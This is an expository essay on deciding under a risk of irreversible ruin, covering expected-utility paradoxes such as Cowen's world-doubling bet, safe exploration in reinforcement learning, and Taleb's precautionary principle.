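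Engineers already calculate in roughly this way. Baumann and colleagues define the standard aim of reinforcement learning (training a machine by rewarding it) as maximising the expected total reward over a whole run of steps. They add that engineers typically discount later rewards. If each trip counts for at least 8.1% less than the one before, the direct route is best however long the career, because the lost deliveries count for too little. So the mistake in the robot example is using a short horizon, and a steep discount can introduce the same mistake unnoticed.

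### A series of bets as one lottery

In Peters's coin toss, staking everything gives the highest mean wealth over any number of rounds, so a longer horizon gives no reason to stake less. A player who wants to stake less has to value the outcomes by something other than the money.

Expected utility lets a gambler evaluate several rounds of a bet as one lottery. If each fair coin toss raises his wealth by 50% or cuts it by 40%, two tosses give him a 25% chance of losing 64%, a 50% chance of losing 10% and a 25% chance of gaining 125%.

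A risk-neutral player values this lottery the same as a certain gain of 10.25%, while a player with logarithmic utility values it the same as a certain loss of 10%. Any finite series of bets can be rewritten as a single lottery, even if the player changes his stakes or stops early, because a complete plan fixes the probability of every final result. Ruin is one of those results, with a probability and a utility like the others. If the player also cares about what happens along the way, such as a year in poverty, he can include that in the description of each result.

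### Doubling the world or ending it

The economist Tyler Cowen has put a harder case to guests on his podcast. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* (2022), he described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth elsewhere and a 49% chance that everything disappears. Anyone can play again as long as the world survives. Bankman-Fried ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX at the time and was later sentenced to 25 years in prison for defrauding its customers (Fortune, 2024). He told Cowen that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare. He accepted the game on the condition that the two Earths could not interact, since people might otherwise have settled the second one anyway.

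Each press multiplies expected value by 1.02:

| Presses | Expected value (today's world = 1) | Chance that anything survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 51% |
| 10 | 1.22 | 0.12% |
| 100 | 7.24 | 6 × 10^−30 |

Counting the whole future makes no difference here, because the future is already part of the stake and doubles with everything else. When Cowen asked whether repeated play would lead Bankman-Fried into nonexistence, Bankman-Fried replied that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence". His arithmetic was right for any fixed number of presses, since a world that survives ten presses is 1,024 times as valuable as it was at the start.

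No stopping point is best for a risk-neutral player, because planning one more press always raises the expected value. But if he never stops, he is certain to end the world, so pressing for ever has an expected value of zero and is worse than stopping by that measure. The practical danger is that someone who decides one press at a time never finds a reason to stop. In the same conversation, Bankman-Fried said that expected-value reasoning becomes confusing once infinities are involved, and a game without end is such a case.

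### What repetition changes

Many people who might be tempted by one press would refuse ten. In 1963 Paul Samuelson proved a theorem that limits when an expected-utility maximiser can think this way. *Risk and Uncertainty* describes how he offered a colleague a coin toss that would win him $200 or lose him $100. The colleague refused, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. He would have needed only 34 wins to come out ahead, which gave him a better than 99% chance of a profit, though he could have lost as much as $10,000.

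Samuelson showed that this was inconsistent if the colleague would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth that the series could bring him to. He would then rather skip the last toss whatever happened in the first 99, so he should prefer 99 tosses to 100, 98 to 99, and so on down to none. The condition matters because a person who grows richer may become willing to take the single bet. Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, shows that accepting a long series of good bets is consistent with expected utility and "quite usual".

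Samuelson remarked that the theorem also works in reverse. If a bet raises expected utility at every level a player might reach, so does any finite series of such bets. Someone who would accept one press of the button no matter how valuable the world had become must therefore accept a hundred. They can't object that repetition makes ruin almost certain, because the expected utility of each press already includes the chance of ruin. A person can accept one press and refuse ten only if they think the gamble becomes less attractive as the world becomes more valuable.

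He might instead use the rule of choosing whichever plan is more likely to leave the world better off than worse off. Samuelson showed that a rule of this kind can lead in a circle, as it does with the button. Pressing once beats not pressing by 51% to 49%, and pressing twice beats pressing once by 26% to 25%, with a tie otherwise. But not pressing beats pressing twice by 74% to 26%.

Samuelson advised his colleague to ask for a hundred bets of $1 against $2, which would spread the original risk instead of adding to it. An insurance company likewise makes each owner safer by dividing its risks among more owners, but nobody can divide a bet on the whole world this way.

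### Curving or bounding the utility function

A curved utility function can make a player risk-averse enough to refuse the button. If utility is the square root of value, today's world has a utility of 1 and one press has an expected utility of 0.51 × √2, or 0.72, so he refuses. But if the chance of success rises to 90%, the expected utility is 1.27 and he presses. The odds look equally good to him after every success, so he keeps pressing until he loses.

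A bounded utility function gives him a point at which to stop pressing. Suppose a world v times as valuable as today's scores v/(1 + v), so that today's world scores 0.5 and no world can score more than 1. He then refuses the 51% button. With a 90% chance of success, he presses twice, is indifferent to a third press, and refuses a fourth. With a 99% chance, he presses six times and then stops.

One drawback of a bounded function is that extra lives count for less in a better world. Doubling the value of today's world adds 0.167 to the score, while doubling that of a world 100 times as valuable adds only 0.005. Anyone who thinks a happy life matters as much in a large civilisation as in a small one will find this hard to accept.

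Another cost follows from a result in Beckstead and Thomas's *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2021). They prove that every theory of uncertain prospects is reckless, timid or non-transitive, and the button illustrates all three:

- A reckless person gives up any sure thing for a tiny enough chance of an enormous gain. Bankman-Fried's answer leads here, because a hundred presses exchange the existing world for a 6 × 10^−30 chance of one about 10^30 times as valuable.
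- A timid person turns down a gain of any size to avoid a tiny increase in risk. With the bounded function above, a player whose world is 999 times as valuable as today's would refuse a 0.2% risk of ruin for any improvement at all.
- A person with non-transitive preferences thinks each extra press an improvement on the plan before it, but denies that a hundred presses are better than none.

Most people's intuitions favor the timid side. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, grants that refusing long shots is intuitively very appealing, but argues that nobody can consistently follow that intuition in every case.

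Cowen put the same bet to the philosopher William MacAskill, a leader of the effective altruism movement, in Conversations with Tyler's *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation (Ep. 156)* (2022). MacAskill's intuitions were timid too, and he wouldn't exchange one galaxy full of bliss for an even chance of 20 billion flourishing ones. But he thought that refusing Cowen's bet could be justified only by assuming that the future is close to an upper limit on value, which he found hard to defend. Refusing a 51% chance of a doubling doesn't require that assumption, since the square-root player refuses it with no upper limit at all. The difficulty does arise for anyone who would refuse a 51% chance of any improvement, however large, because they have to believe that today's world already scores at least 51% of the maximum.

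### Weighting risk directly

Expected utility theory represents caution with a curved utility function, so it attributes all caution to how much people value each outcome. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak argues that this fails to distinguish two kinds of people who would both prefer $50 to a coin toss for $100. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy a second $50 as much as the first, but would rather be sure of getting something.

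Buchak's evidence that this difference matters includes a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s:

| | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Choice 1 | 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing | 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing |
| Choice 2 | 10% chance of $5 million, 89% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | $1 million for certain |

Most people take the first option in choice 1 and the second in choice 2. No utility function allows both, because the choices differ only in an 89% chance that pays nothing in both options of one choice and $1 million in both options of the other. That shared part cancels out when the two options' expected utilities are compared.

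Buchak's alternative is to start with the utility of the worst outcome and add the possible gain, weighted by a function r of its probability. For a gamble with two outcomes and a probability p of the better one, the value is:

u(worst) + r(p) × [u(best) − u(worst)]

Expected utility is the special case in which r(p) equals p. A cautious person might use p² instead. The 51% button then scores 0.26 × 2, or 0.52, so he refuses it while still counting the second Earth as fully equal to the first. But a 90% button scores 1.62, and each further press multiplies the score by 1.62 again. The four rules lead to these numbers of presses:

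| Rule | 51% chance of success | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk neutrality | no limit | no limit | no limit |
| Square root of value | none | no limit | no limit |
| Bounded function v/(1 + v) | none | 2 or 3 | 6 |
| Risk weighting with r(p) = p² | none | no limit | no limit |

Risk weighting can also recommend ruin. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, applies risk weighting to longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are to secure a long future for humanity and make it a good one. His model includes a long happy future with a probability of 1 in 100,000 and an equally long miserable one with a probability of 1 in 10 million. A donation that makes extinction slightly less likely raises both probabilities in the same proportion. Its expected value is positive because the happy future is a hundred times more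 likely, and it equals that of about a billion years of extremely happy human life.

With more than two outcomes, Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* weights each step up to a better outcome by r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well. If r(p) is p², the chance of the happy future counts as only 1 in 10 billion, while the chance of the miserable one counts as about 2 in 10 million. The miserable future now outweighs the happy one, so the best choice in the model is to hasten extinction. A risk-averse person gives extra weight to the worst outcome, which in this model is the miserable future, not extinction.

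Pettigrew expects many readers to take this as a reason to reject the longtermist's assumptions, but he stays neutral. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* replies that a very risk-averse person might still do better to work on the dangers humanity would face in a long future than to prevent that future. The objection is good because Pettigrew's model has no option that reduces only the chance of misery.

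Pettigrew also suggests that a moral decision should reflect the risk attitudes of everyone it affects. According to *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, there is no known way to do this when the decision changes who will exist, as any decision about extinction does.

### Refusing to calculate at this scale

Cowen himself thinks that nobody should take the bet and that no theory is needed to explain why. He told MacAskill that utilitarian reasoning suits middle-sized questions, such as whether rent control works, but not very large ones. MacAskill asked whether it stops applying at a thousand lives, a million or a billion, since nothing seems to change in kind along the way. Cowen answered that paradoxes appear at the extremes even when probability isn't involved. His example was the repugnant conclusion, the claim that a large enough population with lives barely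 worth living would be better than a smaller one whose members flourish.

MacAskill gives some weight to several moral views, so he would want better odds than 51%. Cowen offered him 90% odds on each of 200 rounds. The chance of surviving all 200 is about 1 in 1.4 billion, though the expected value of playing them is about 10^51 times that of today's world. Better odds on each round give little protection to a player who has no reason to stop.

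Cowen's position gives an easy answer to the button, but it is less useful for ordinary decisions about large risks. If a policy would bring great benefits and raise the risk of extinction from 1% to 1.1%, someone has to decide whether the benefits are worth it, and they can't do that if they refuse to calculate.

### When the future has no expected value

Risk-neutral reasoning also assumes that the expected value of the future exists. The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson disputes this in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (2026), using the Pasadena game as an illustration. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads. If that takes n tosses, he wins 2^n/n when n is odd and loses the same amount when n is even. Multiplying each result by its probability and adding them up gives:

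1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

In this order the terms add up to about 0.69, but in other orders they can add up to any number, so the game has no expected value.

Wilkinson's model of the distant future has a similar problem. Humanity spreads into clusters so far apart that a disaster in one can't reach the others. Each cluster can found new ones or die out, and founding is at least as likely as dying out. Very large totals of life are then probable enough to make the average total infinite. Because those lives might be good or bad overall, the expected value is the sum of a positive infinity and a negative one, which is undefined. Anyone who gives this model a probability above zero therefore gets an undefined expected value for the future as a whole. They can't use expected value alone to rank saving a child's life above doing nothing, or a lower risk of extinction above a higher one.

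A sufficiently curved utility function, such as the cube root of value for both gains and losses, solves the problem by making both parts finite. Wilkinson prefers to keep risk neutrality and extend expected value theory. One earlier extension compares two options percentile by percentile and averages the differences. It ranks saving the child above doing nothing, but cannot rank options that differ in the probability of extinction. Wilkinson's version leaves out an equal slice of probability at each end of the range, compares the rest, and then shrinks the slices towards zero. This ranks the options in both cases.

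The extension has two drawbacks. It violates Independence, the principle that if A is better than B, a given chance of A is better than the same chance of B when everything else is equal. The usual answers to Allais's choices also violate it. Under the extension, even the slightest increase in the probability of a long future that is good on balance is also worth more than any finite benefit to people alive now. Wilkinson suspects that every faithful extension of expected value would have this result.

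The problem of undefined values depends on unlimited value and a fat tail, so it can arise without a repeated gamble. Someone with a bounded utility function avoids it and also has a reason to stop pressing the button. He can also use ordinary expected value to reject the robot's direct route if he looks far enough ahead. The ruin arguments therefore mainly count against risk neutrality and short horizons, and they don't refute expected utility. Buchak's challenge to expected utility is more basic, but it starts from choices about money in which nobody is ruined.

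## Learning when some mistakes are permanent

The delivery robot's owner can choose the better route because he knows that the direct one carries a 1% risk on every trip. A robot that had to discover this risk would learn of it only when it was destroyed, too late to use the knowledge. Trial and error works well when a learner can recover from every mistake, but not when one of the things it might try would leave it unable to continue.

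Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI research that studies learning by trial and error. The learner, or agent, observes the state it is in, takes an action, receives a numerical reward and moves to a new state. It doesn't know beforehand where each action leads. The agent's rule for choosing actions is called its policy, and the usual aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward. To find it, the agent has to explore by sometimes taking an action that doesn't look best to see what happens.

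### How the standard theory avoids danger

Most theory in the field relies on assumptions that make exploration safe. One common assumption is that a suitable policy can get from any state to any other, so an agent can always recover from a mistake and do better. Researchers call such environments ergodic, though here the word does not mean that time and ensemble averages are equal. Cohen, Catt and Hutter point out in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) that these environments contain no real danger. Another common assumption is that someone regularly returns the agent to its starting point, as when a video game restarts.

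A less obvious way to remove the danger is to judge an agent only by how well it does from its current position. An agent in a trap then counts as a success, because all its available actions are equally bad. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), argues that none of this suits robotic cars, since good driving after a crash can't make up for the crash.

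### Two buttons

The same paper describes a "Heaven or Hell" problem that shows what goes wrong without these assumptions. Suppose an agent has two buttons that look alike, and it can't undo its first press. One button gives the agent 1 point in every round from then on, and the other destroys the agent, which then gets nothing.

If the agent presses the left button with probability a, its average total over T rounds is aT when the left button is the good one and (1 − a)T when the right button is. The smaller of these can't be more than T/2. So whatever rule the agent follows, at least one arrangement of the buttons makes it miss at least half the available points on average. Pressing neither earns nothing. If the agent could start again after a bad press, it would lose a single point and then earn 1 in every later round.

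The usual measure of this loss is regret, the gap between the agent's expected total reward and that of some reference policy. A learning algorithm succeeds if its average regret per round shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows. With the two buttons, no algorithm can guarantee average regret below one half.

Permanence also changes when it is worth exploring. Suppose the agent has 100 rounds and knows that one button gives 0.6 points a round. The other button gives 1 point every round if it is good and nothing if it is bad. If the agent can go back after a bad press, trying the unknown button could lose it at most 0.6 points and gain it 40, so it should try if it sees more than about a 1.5% chance that the button is good. If a bad press is fatal, the agent could lose all 60 points it would have got from the known button, and the chance has to be above 60%. With a million rounds, the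 first threshold falls to about 0.00015%, while the second is still 60%.

Expected value gives a clear answer in each case once the agent has a probability that the unknown button is good. But if pressing a bad button is fatal, the agent can't refine its estimate by experiment and survive to use the result.

### Keeping a way back

One response is for the agent to explore only where it can probably get back. Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel proposed such a method in 2012. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) lists it among methods that use Bayesian inference, which updates probabilities as evidence comes in, and that offer no bound on regret.

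The approach depends on the agent having good beliefs about actions it has not tried. The chance of being able to return must also be high over the whole exploration, not just at each step. If each of 100 independent steps has a 99% chance of being reversible, there is only a 37% chance that all of them are. A strict version of the rule also forbids permanent improvements as well as permanent losses. It would reject both buttons in the Heaven or Hell problem, because neither allows a return.

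### Agents that never stop exploring

A more ambitious agent would explore until it had learned to act optimally in whatever environment it was in. Cohen and colleagues study asymptotically optimal agents, whose expected future reward approaches the best available from their current position in every environment with computable probabilities. They prove that, under one assumption about the true environment, such an agent is certain to end up destroyed or incapacitated. An incapacitated agent is one that eventually stops getting recognisable opportunities to destroy itself. For a person or an autopilot, that would mean losing many ordinary abilities.

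The proof supposes that the agent tries some course of action only a finite number of times. Some possible environment matches everything the agent has seen, but would give it the maximum reward forever if it tried that course of action once more. An agent that must become optimal in every environment can't ignore this possibility, so it has to keep trying every course of action indefinitely. If one of them has at least some fixed chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent is certain to be destroyed eventually, like someone who never stops playing Russian roulette.

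The theorem assumes that the true environment offers no way to earn nearly the maximum reward forever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring. A slightly weaker version covers agents that become optimal only on average over time. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) had already noted that an asymptotically optimal agent must explore every trap, in case it leads to high reward.

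One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out on a lot.

The theorem doesn't apply to every agent that maximises expected reward. Cohen and colleagues give an example of one that sensibly gives up exploring. In each round it can take a guaranteed half point or try an action that gives nothing until some unknown round and a full point from then on. It starts with a 50% belief that the action will never give a point, and it values each round 10% less than the one before. Trying once at the start raises its expected discounted average reward from 0.5 to about 0.59 points per round. But if a try in round 100 fails, the chance that the action will never give a point is about 99%, and another try isn't worth losing the half point. This agent might miss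 a reward that it could have had for ever, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. The demand for a guarantee in every possible environment leads to destruction, and an agent that maximises expected reward doesn't have to meet that demand.

### Asking someone who knows

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn by watching the mentor, the more likely it is to hand over control. Its initial uncertainty is finite, so the amount it can learn is limited, and the chance of handing over eventually falls to zero. In the long run, Mentee earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

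They tested Mentee on a grid of 100 squares, each with a 20% chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than its mentor and better than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It handed control to the mentor in about 7% of steps. The guarantee makes only Mentee's exploration safe, so a false belief could still lead it into a trap while it was doing what it thought best.

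The 2024 paper by Plaut and colleagues puts a limit on the chance of catastrophe itself. In each round, the agent meets a new situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what he would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the product of these probabilities over all rounds is the chance of never having one. The agent never observes the probabilities, so it learns only from the mentor's answers.

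The agent has to reuse old answers if it is to need fewer questions over time. Plaut and colleagues assume that an answer from one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. If the two situations are a distance d apart, using the old answer changes the risk by at most L × d, where L is a constant. A doctor makes the same assumption when treating a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray like a 3 mm one.

This isn't enough if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. Suppose situations lie on a line from 0 to 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections, and that knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent predict it in another. In the paper's construction, with L = 1, a wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. An agent that asks only 1,000 questions in a million rounds has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. It will be wrong in about 450,000 rounds, so its chance of avoiding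 catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, even though the mentor would have been perfectly safe. Plaut and colleagues prove that any agent that asks questions ever more rarely can face a problem of this kind, where catastrophe is almost certain if the run is long enough.

The outlook is much better if the mentor's policy comes from a known family that is simple enough to learn if no mistake were catastrophic. The agent predicts what the mentor would do and follows the prediction if it has seen the mentor choose that action in a sufficiently similar situation. Otherwise, it asks for help. As the planned number of rounds grows, the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help shrinks to zero, and so does its total extra chance of catastrophe compared with the mentor's. An agent that plans to run for longer has to require closer similarity from the start, because small risks will have more time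 to add up.

The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this to agents that must also earn rewards, in environments with irreversible actions, infinitely many states and no restarts. The agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while its questions become rarer. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the limit on the number of questions in T rounds grows in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Leaving out constant factors, this gives:

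| Numbers needed to describe a situation | Rounds until the limit falls to 10% of rounds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 1 million |
| 10 | 10^22 |

These are worst-case limits, and a real agent might need far fewer questions. But most real situations take more than ten numbers to describe, and Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. The algorithm also has to measure perfectly how unfamiliar a situation is, which nobody yet knows how to do. Above all, the result guarantees only that the agent will do nearly as well as its mentor, so it offers little protection if the mentor is reckless.

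In the follow-up *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025), the agent has no mentor and chooses between following a given policy and doing nothing. Plaut's algorithm experiments only in situations close enough to familiar ones that a mistake can't be catastrophic. Its average regret shrinks to zero when situations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. No algorithm can achieve this if every situation is far from anything familiar, because it can't safely start experimenting in any of them.

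### Learning to bet on the coin toss

A learner can also do badly when no single mistake is final. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, let an agent choose what share of its wealth to stake on each round of Peters's coin toss. They trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm, for 100,000 games. They then played the trained policy 100 times, for 1,000 tosses each, starting with 100 units of money:

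| What the agent's reward measured | Median final wealth | Mean final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Change in wealth | 0.00025 | 115 |
| Change in the logarithm of wealth | 5,645 | 15,883 |
| Change in a transformation learned from data | 17,517 | 956,884 |

The agent in the first row was trying to maximise expected wealth, which is best done by staking everything. In practice it got neither a good typical result nor a mean close to the 1.5 × 10^23 units that staking everything yields in theory, because the enormous wins behind that figure are too rare to appear in any test. When Baumann and colleagues played the first policy a million times, a few lucky runs raised its mean to about 48,000 units.

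With the logarithm as the reward, the best stake is the Kelly fraction, which is 25% here. Always staking 25% gives a median of about 50,000 after 1,000 tosses, so neither of the improved agents had fully learned the best strategy. The figures vary from one training run to another, so they don't show that the learned transformation is better than the logarithm.

Learning the transformation from data is useful because the rules of a real task are usually unknown. The method records one run of the game and estimates how the typical size of a change depends on the current total. It then rescales the totals so that changes vary by about the same amount at every level. In the coin toss, changes are proportional to wealth, so the learned transformation resembles a logarithm.

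Baumann and colleagues also tried the method on two simulated control tasks, with five runs of each. They trained an agent to balance a pole on a cart, then doubled the length of both the pole and the test. The new method did slightly better than the standard one. In the other task, a robot arm had to reach a target. When they made one of the arm's links 50% longer after training, the new method still succeeded, but the standard one got close to the lowest possible reward.

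Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, combine the usual expected total reward with an estimate of the growth rate along a single path. They estimate that rate by applying a modified geometric mean to the rewards from a few consecutive steps. In a simulated Moon landing, the combined method gave a higher median reward than the standard method at every weight they tried for the growth term, and in a pole-balancing task it did so at most weights.

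A third method repeats the same choice several times within each training game, so that the agent learns from how gains and losses compound. According to the 2026 review by Baumann and colleagues, all three methods can learn a winning policy for the coin toss, but researchers have tried them only in fairly simple environments.

None of these methods would reveal which of two untried buttons is fatal. The coin-toss agents could learn from 100,000 practice games because each game began with a fresh 100 units, and Sheng and Baumann's theory assumes that every state is reachable from every other. Rewarding growth changes how an agent values risks it has already learned about, much as a logarithmic utility function would, but it doesn't give the agent a safe way to learn about new ones.

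### How people learn about ruin

People have the same problem, since someone who finds the fatal dose of a poison by taking it can't use the answer. They have to learn about ruin from models, small trials, other people's experience or steps that can be reversed. Cohen and colleagues compare this to raising children. Parents try to arrange a child's surroundings so that she can recover from her mistakes, and might break an arm but not her neck. By the time she is on her own, she should know enough to recognise which unknown things are too dangerous to try.

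People can let a model fail as many times as they like, but what they learn from it may not hold in the real world. The standard robot-arm controller failed after the length of one link was changed. Small trials have a similar weakness, because they are informative only if the harm also appears on a small scale. A bank can make a hundred loans to learn how often borrowers default before it makes a hundred thousand, but it will learn little from them about a crash that bankrupts most borrowers at once.

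People can learn from mistakes that were final for those who made them. A bankrupt firm can't use what it has learned, but its competitors can. If a catastrophe killed everyone, though, no one would be left to learn from it, and no civilisation can learn about the danger beforehand from another that has already faced it.

Reversible steps avoid this problem, though they may mean giving up some benefits. *SIGMA* (2026), a paper on training AI models to follow a written specification, includes a rule that favours caution when consequences may be irreversible. Under the rule, the model should accept "a worse expected outcome in exchange for a reduction in variance", partly on the grounds that missed opportunities usually return while catastrophic errors are permanent. But a full expected-value calculation already includes that difference. If an opportunity will return, declining it only delays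 the benefit, so caution may have the higher expected value. Following the rule sacrifices expected value only when caution still has the lower expected value once the chance to try again is counted.

The 100-round button game shows how much the ability to recover from a mistake can be worth. Suppose the agent thinks the unknown button is equally likely to be good or bad. If a bad press is fatal, it should keep pressing the known button and earn 60 points. If it can return to the known button after a bad press, it should try the unknown one, for an expected total of 79.7 points. A risk-neutral agent should therefore be willing to give up as many as 19.7 points, almost a third of what it could safely earn, to make the experiment reversible.

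## Taleb's precautionary principle for ruin problems

An agent that knows its odds can calculate what a reversible experiment is worth, but governments often have to decide on a new technology without knowing them. Taleb and colleagues wrote their 2014 paper for such cases. They propose that when an action might severely harm the whole public, its proponents should have to show with near-certainty that it is safe. When the possible harm is system-wide ruin, they propose a stricter rule, ruin-based precaution, which is to refuse any action with a real chance of causing it, whatever the benefits.

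Earlier precautionary principles were broader and milder. The 1992 Rio Declaration held that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The philosopher Rupert Read, who co-wrote the 2014 paper, later objected that full certainty never exists, so the Rio principle seems to apply to everything (Read and Burnham, in *Risky Business*). The 2014 version applies to far fewer cases but doesn't require precautions to be cost-effective.

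### From irreversibility to a ban

Taleb and colleagues start from the fact that a system can recover from a large loss but not from ruin. They add that small risks of ruin accumulate, and conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable". This conclusion is too strong, because ruin is certain only if the risk doesn't fall fast enough over time, and a risk that people take only once doesn't accumulate.

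The next premise is that ruin does infinite harm, because Taleb and colleagues add up destruction over the time it lasts, and ruin lasts forever. Infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, and they assume that gains are always finite. No benefit could then justify even the smallest chance of ruin.

This is the weakest step. By the same measure, the permanent loss of one beetle species is an infinite harm, and the permanent eradication of smallpox is an infinite gain. If humanity will eventually die out, both are finite, and so is the loss from dying out sooner. Taleb and colleagues also point out that destroying everything is more than ten times as bad as destroying a tenth of it, because total destruction also takes away the future. That is a good reason to count ruin as far worse than its immediate damage, but the loss is infinite only if the future would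 have been infinitely valuable.

They also argue that evidence of ruin comes too late to use, and that a short record without disaster is weak evidence of safety. They do accept very long records as evidence, and treat the risk from natural variations as practically zero because the Earth has survived trillions of them over three billion years.

This premise holds only when the evidence is ruin itself. Taleb and colleagues themselves rely on evidence available before ruin when they argue that scientists can identify a systemic risk from how a harm would spread, without calculating its probability.

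Their last premise is that uncertainty makes ruin more likely, so ignorance is a reason for caution. They therefore put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the action. *Are some risks just too big to take?*, the University of East Anglia's account of Read's work, goes beyond near-certainty and requires proponents to show that the risk of ruin is zero, provided that some alternative avoids the risk.

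### Why uncertainty raises the chance of ruin

Taleb and colleagues argue that the unreliability of climate models is a reason to do more about climate change, because a less reliable forecast leaves more room for an extreme result. Some people who distrust the models conclude instead that the world should do less.

Suppose an action brings neither gain nor loss on average, but a loss of 20 units would be ruinous. The table below compares a normal distribution, which has thin tails, with a Student-t distribution with two degrees of freedom. The Student-t is also bell-shaped but has fat tails, so doubling the size of a large loss makes it only about a quarter as likely.

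| Half of all results fall within | Chance of ruin, thin tails | Chance of ruin, fat tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit of the average | about 1 in 10^41 | 0.19% |
| 2 units | about 1 in 130 billion | 0.73% |
| 4 units | 0.04% | 2.8% |

The first doubling of uncertainty multiplies the thin-tailed risk by about 10^30, but the risk is still negligible. The fat-tailed risk only quadruples, but this adds more than half a percentage point. Taleb and colleagues mean this absolute increase when they say that uncertainty matters more for fat tails. They describe a rise in thin-tailed risk from 10^−40 to 10^−30 as not very worrying. The last row shows that thin tails offer less protection once uncertainty is large enough.

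In this comparison, the average stays fixed and ruin is far from it. Someone who doubts a climate model may think its average forecast is too high, and a lower average would reduce the chance of ruin. If ruin is already the likely outcome, more uncertainty makes it less likely. A patient with a disease that is almost always fatal may have good reason to try an unpredictable treatment.

### Which risks the rule covers

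Taleb and colleagues limit the rule to fat-tailed harms that can spread through a whole system:

| | Local harm | Systemic harm |
|---|---|---|
| Thin tails | Safe | Safe, with calculated risks |
| Fat tails | Safe, with rigorous risk management | The precautionary principle applies |

The rule doesn't apply to crossing the road because one pedestrian's death doesn't cause others. Taleb and colleagues also exempt vaccines, and they exempt antibiotics as long as their use remains local. They say the rule permits innovation by trial and error if each failure stays small enough for others to learn from.

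Taleb and colleagues would apply the precautionary principle to nuclear power on a large scale but not on a small one. A meltdown can do great damage, but researchers have studied the risks extensively and the harm from a single plant is far from global, so governments can weigh the costs and benefits of each plant. Taleb and colleagues also worry about waste that stays dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years. The paper discloses that a nuclear industry association, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, had paid Taleb for lectures on risk.

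Taleb and his coauthors apply the precautionary principle to genetically modified crops at any scale. Such crops can breed with wild plants, after which nobody can separate the two. In 2014, they already made up almost 90% of American corn and 94% of soybeans. Traditional breeding changes plants gradually, and a harmful variety usually dies out locally. Genetic engineers, however, can move a gene from a fish to a tomato, and growers can plant the result over huge areas before anyone has seen its long-term effects.

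Supporters of genetically modified crops say they could prevent famine. Taleb and colleagues compare this argument to urging poor people to play Russian roulette for money. They blame hunger on bad policy, and estimate that the corn America turns into ethanol could feed two thirds of a billion people.

The economist Martin Weitzman, who also favoured precaution against catastrophe, thought genetically modified crops far less dangerous than climate change. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he argued that nature has already tried countless combinations of genes over millions of years, so a plant that people have designed for their own purposes is unlikely to outcompete the plants that survived in the wild. Taleb and colleagues answer that a natural mutation has to compete for many generations before it becomes common, while an engineered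 one can become common at once.

Both sides therefore appeal to the long record of evolution but disagree about whether it covers engineered genes. The table of tails and exposure can't settle that disagreement, because someone must first judge whether a route to ruin is plausible. Taleb and colleagues show that modified genes can spread, but say much less about how this would destroy an ecosystem or a civilisation.

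Defenders of a Philippine Supreme Court decision against genetically modified crops cited the 2014 paper. Read and Burnham describe the decision as the first anywhere to rest decisively on the precautionary principle. The court set it aside in 2016 because the field trials in dispute had already ended.

### What survives if the cost is finite

Only two of the paper's claims depend on ruin being infinitely harmful: that no benefit can outweigh a risk of ruin, and that every probability above zero is too high. Even if the harm is finite, ruin is irreversible, evidence of it comes late, and repetition and uncertainty affect its probability in the same way.

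Suppose ruin would be a million times as bad as a project would be good. A risk-neutral government should approve the project only if the chance of ruin is below one in a million. Its adviser is 90% sure that the chance is one in a billion, but thinks there is a 10% possibility that it is 1 in 10,000. The average chance of ruin is about 1 in 100,000, so the government should refuse, even though the adviser thinks the project is probably safe. If further research reduces that 10% to 0.5%, the average falls to about one in two million and the project becomes worthwhile.

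In this example, the proponents still have to supply evidence, and the adviser's uncertainty still counts against them. But they can meet the standard because the loss from ruin is finite. If the loss were infinite, no research would be enough unless it reduced the chance of ruin to exactly zero.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Taleb and colleagues assume that ruin is infinitely harmful. In Weitzman's model of climate change, an ordinary expected-utility calculation produces an infinity once it includes people's uncertainty about the spread of possible outcomes. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem and described it as a "generalized precautionary principle".

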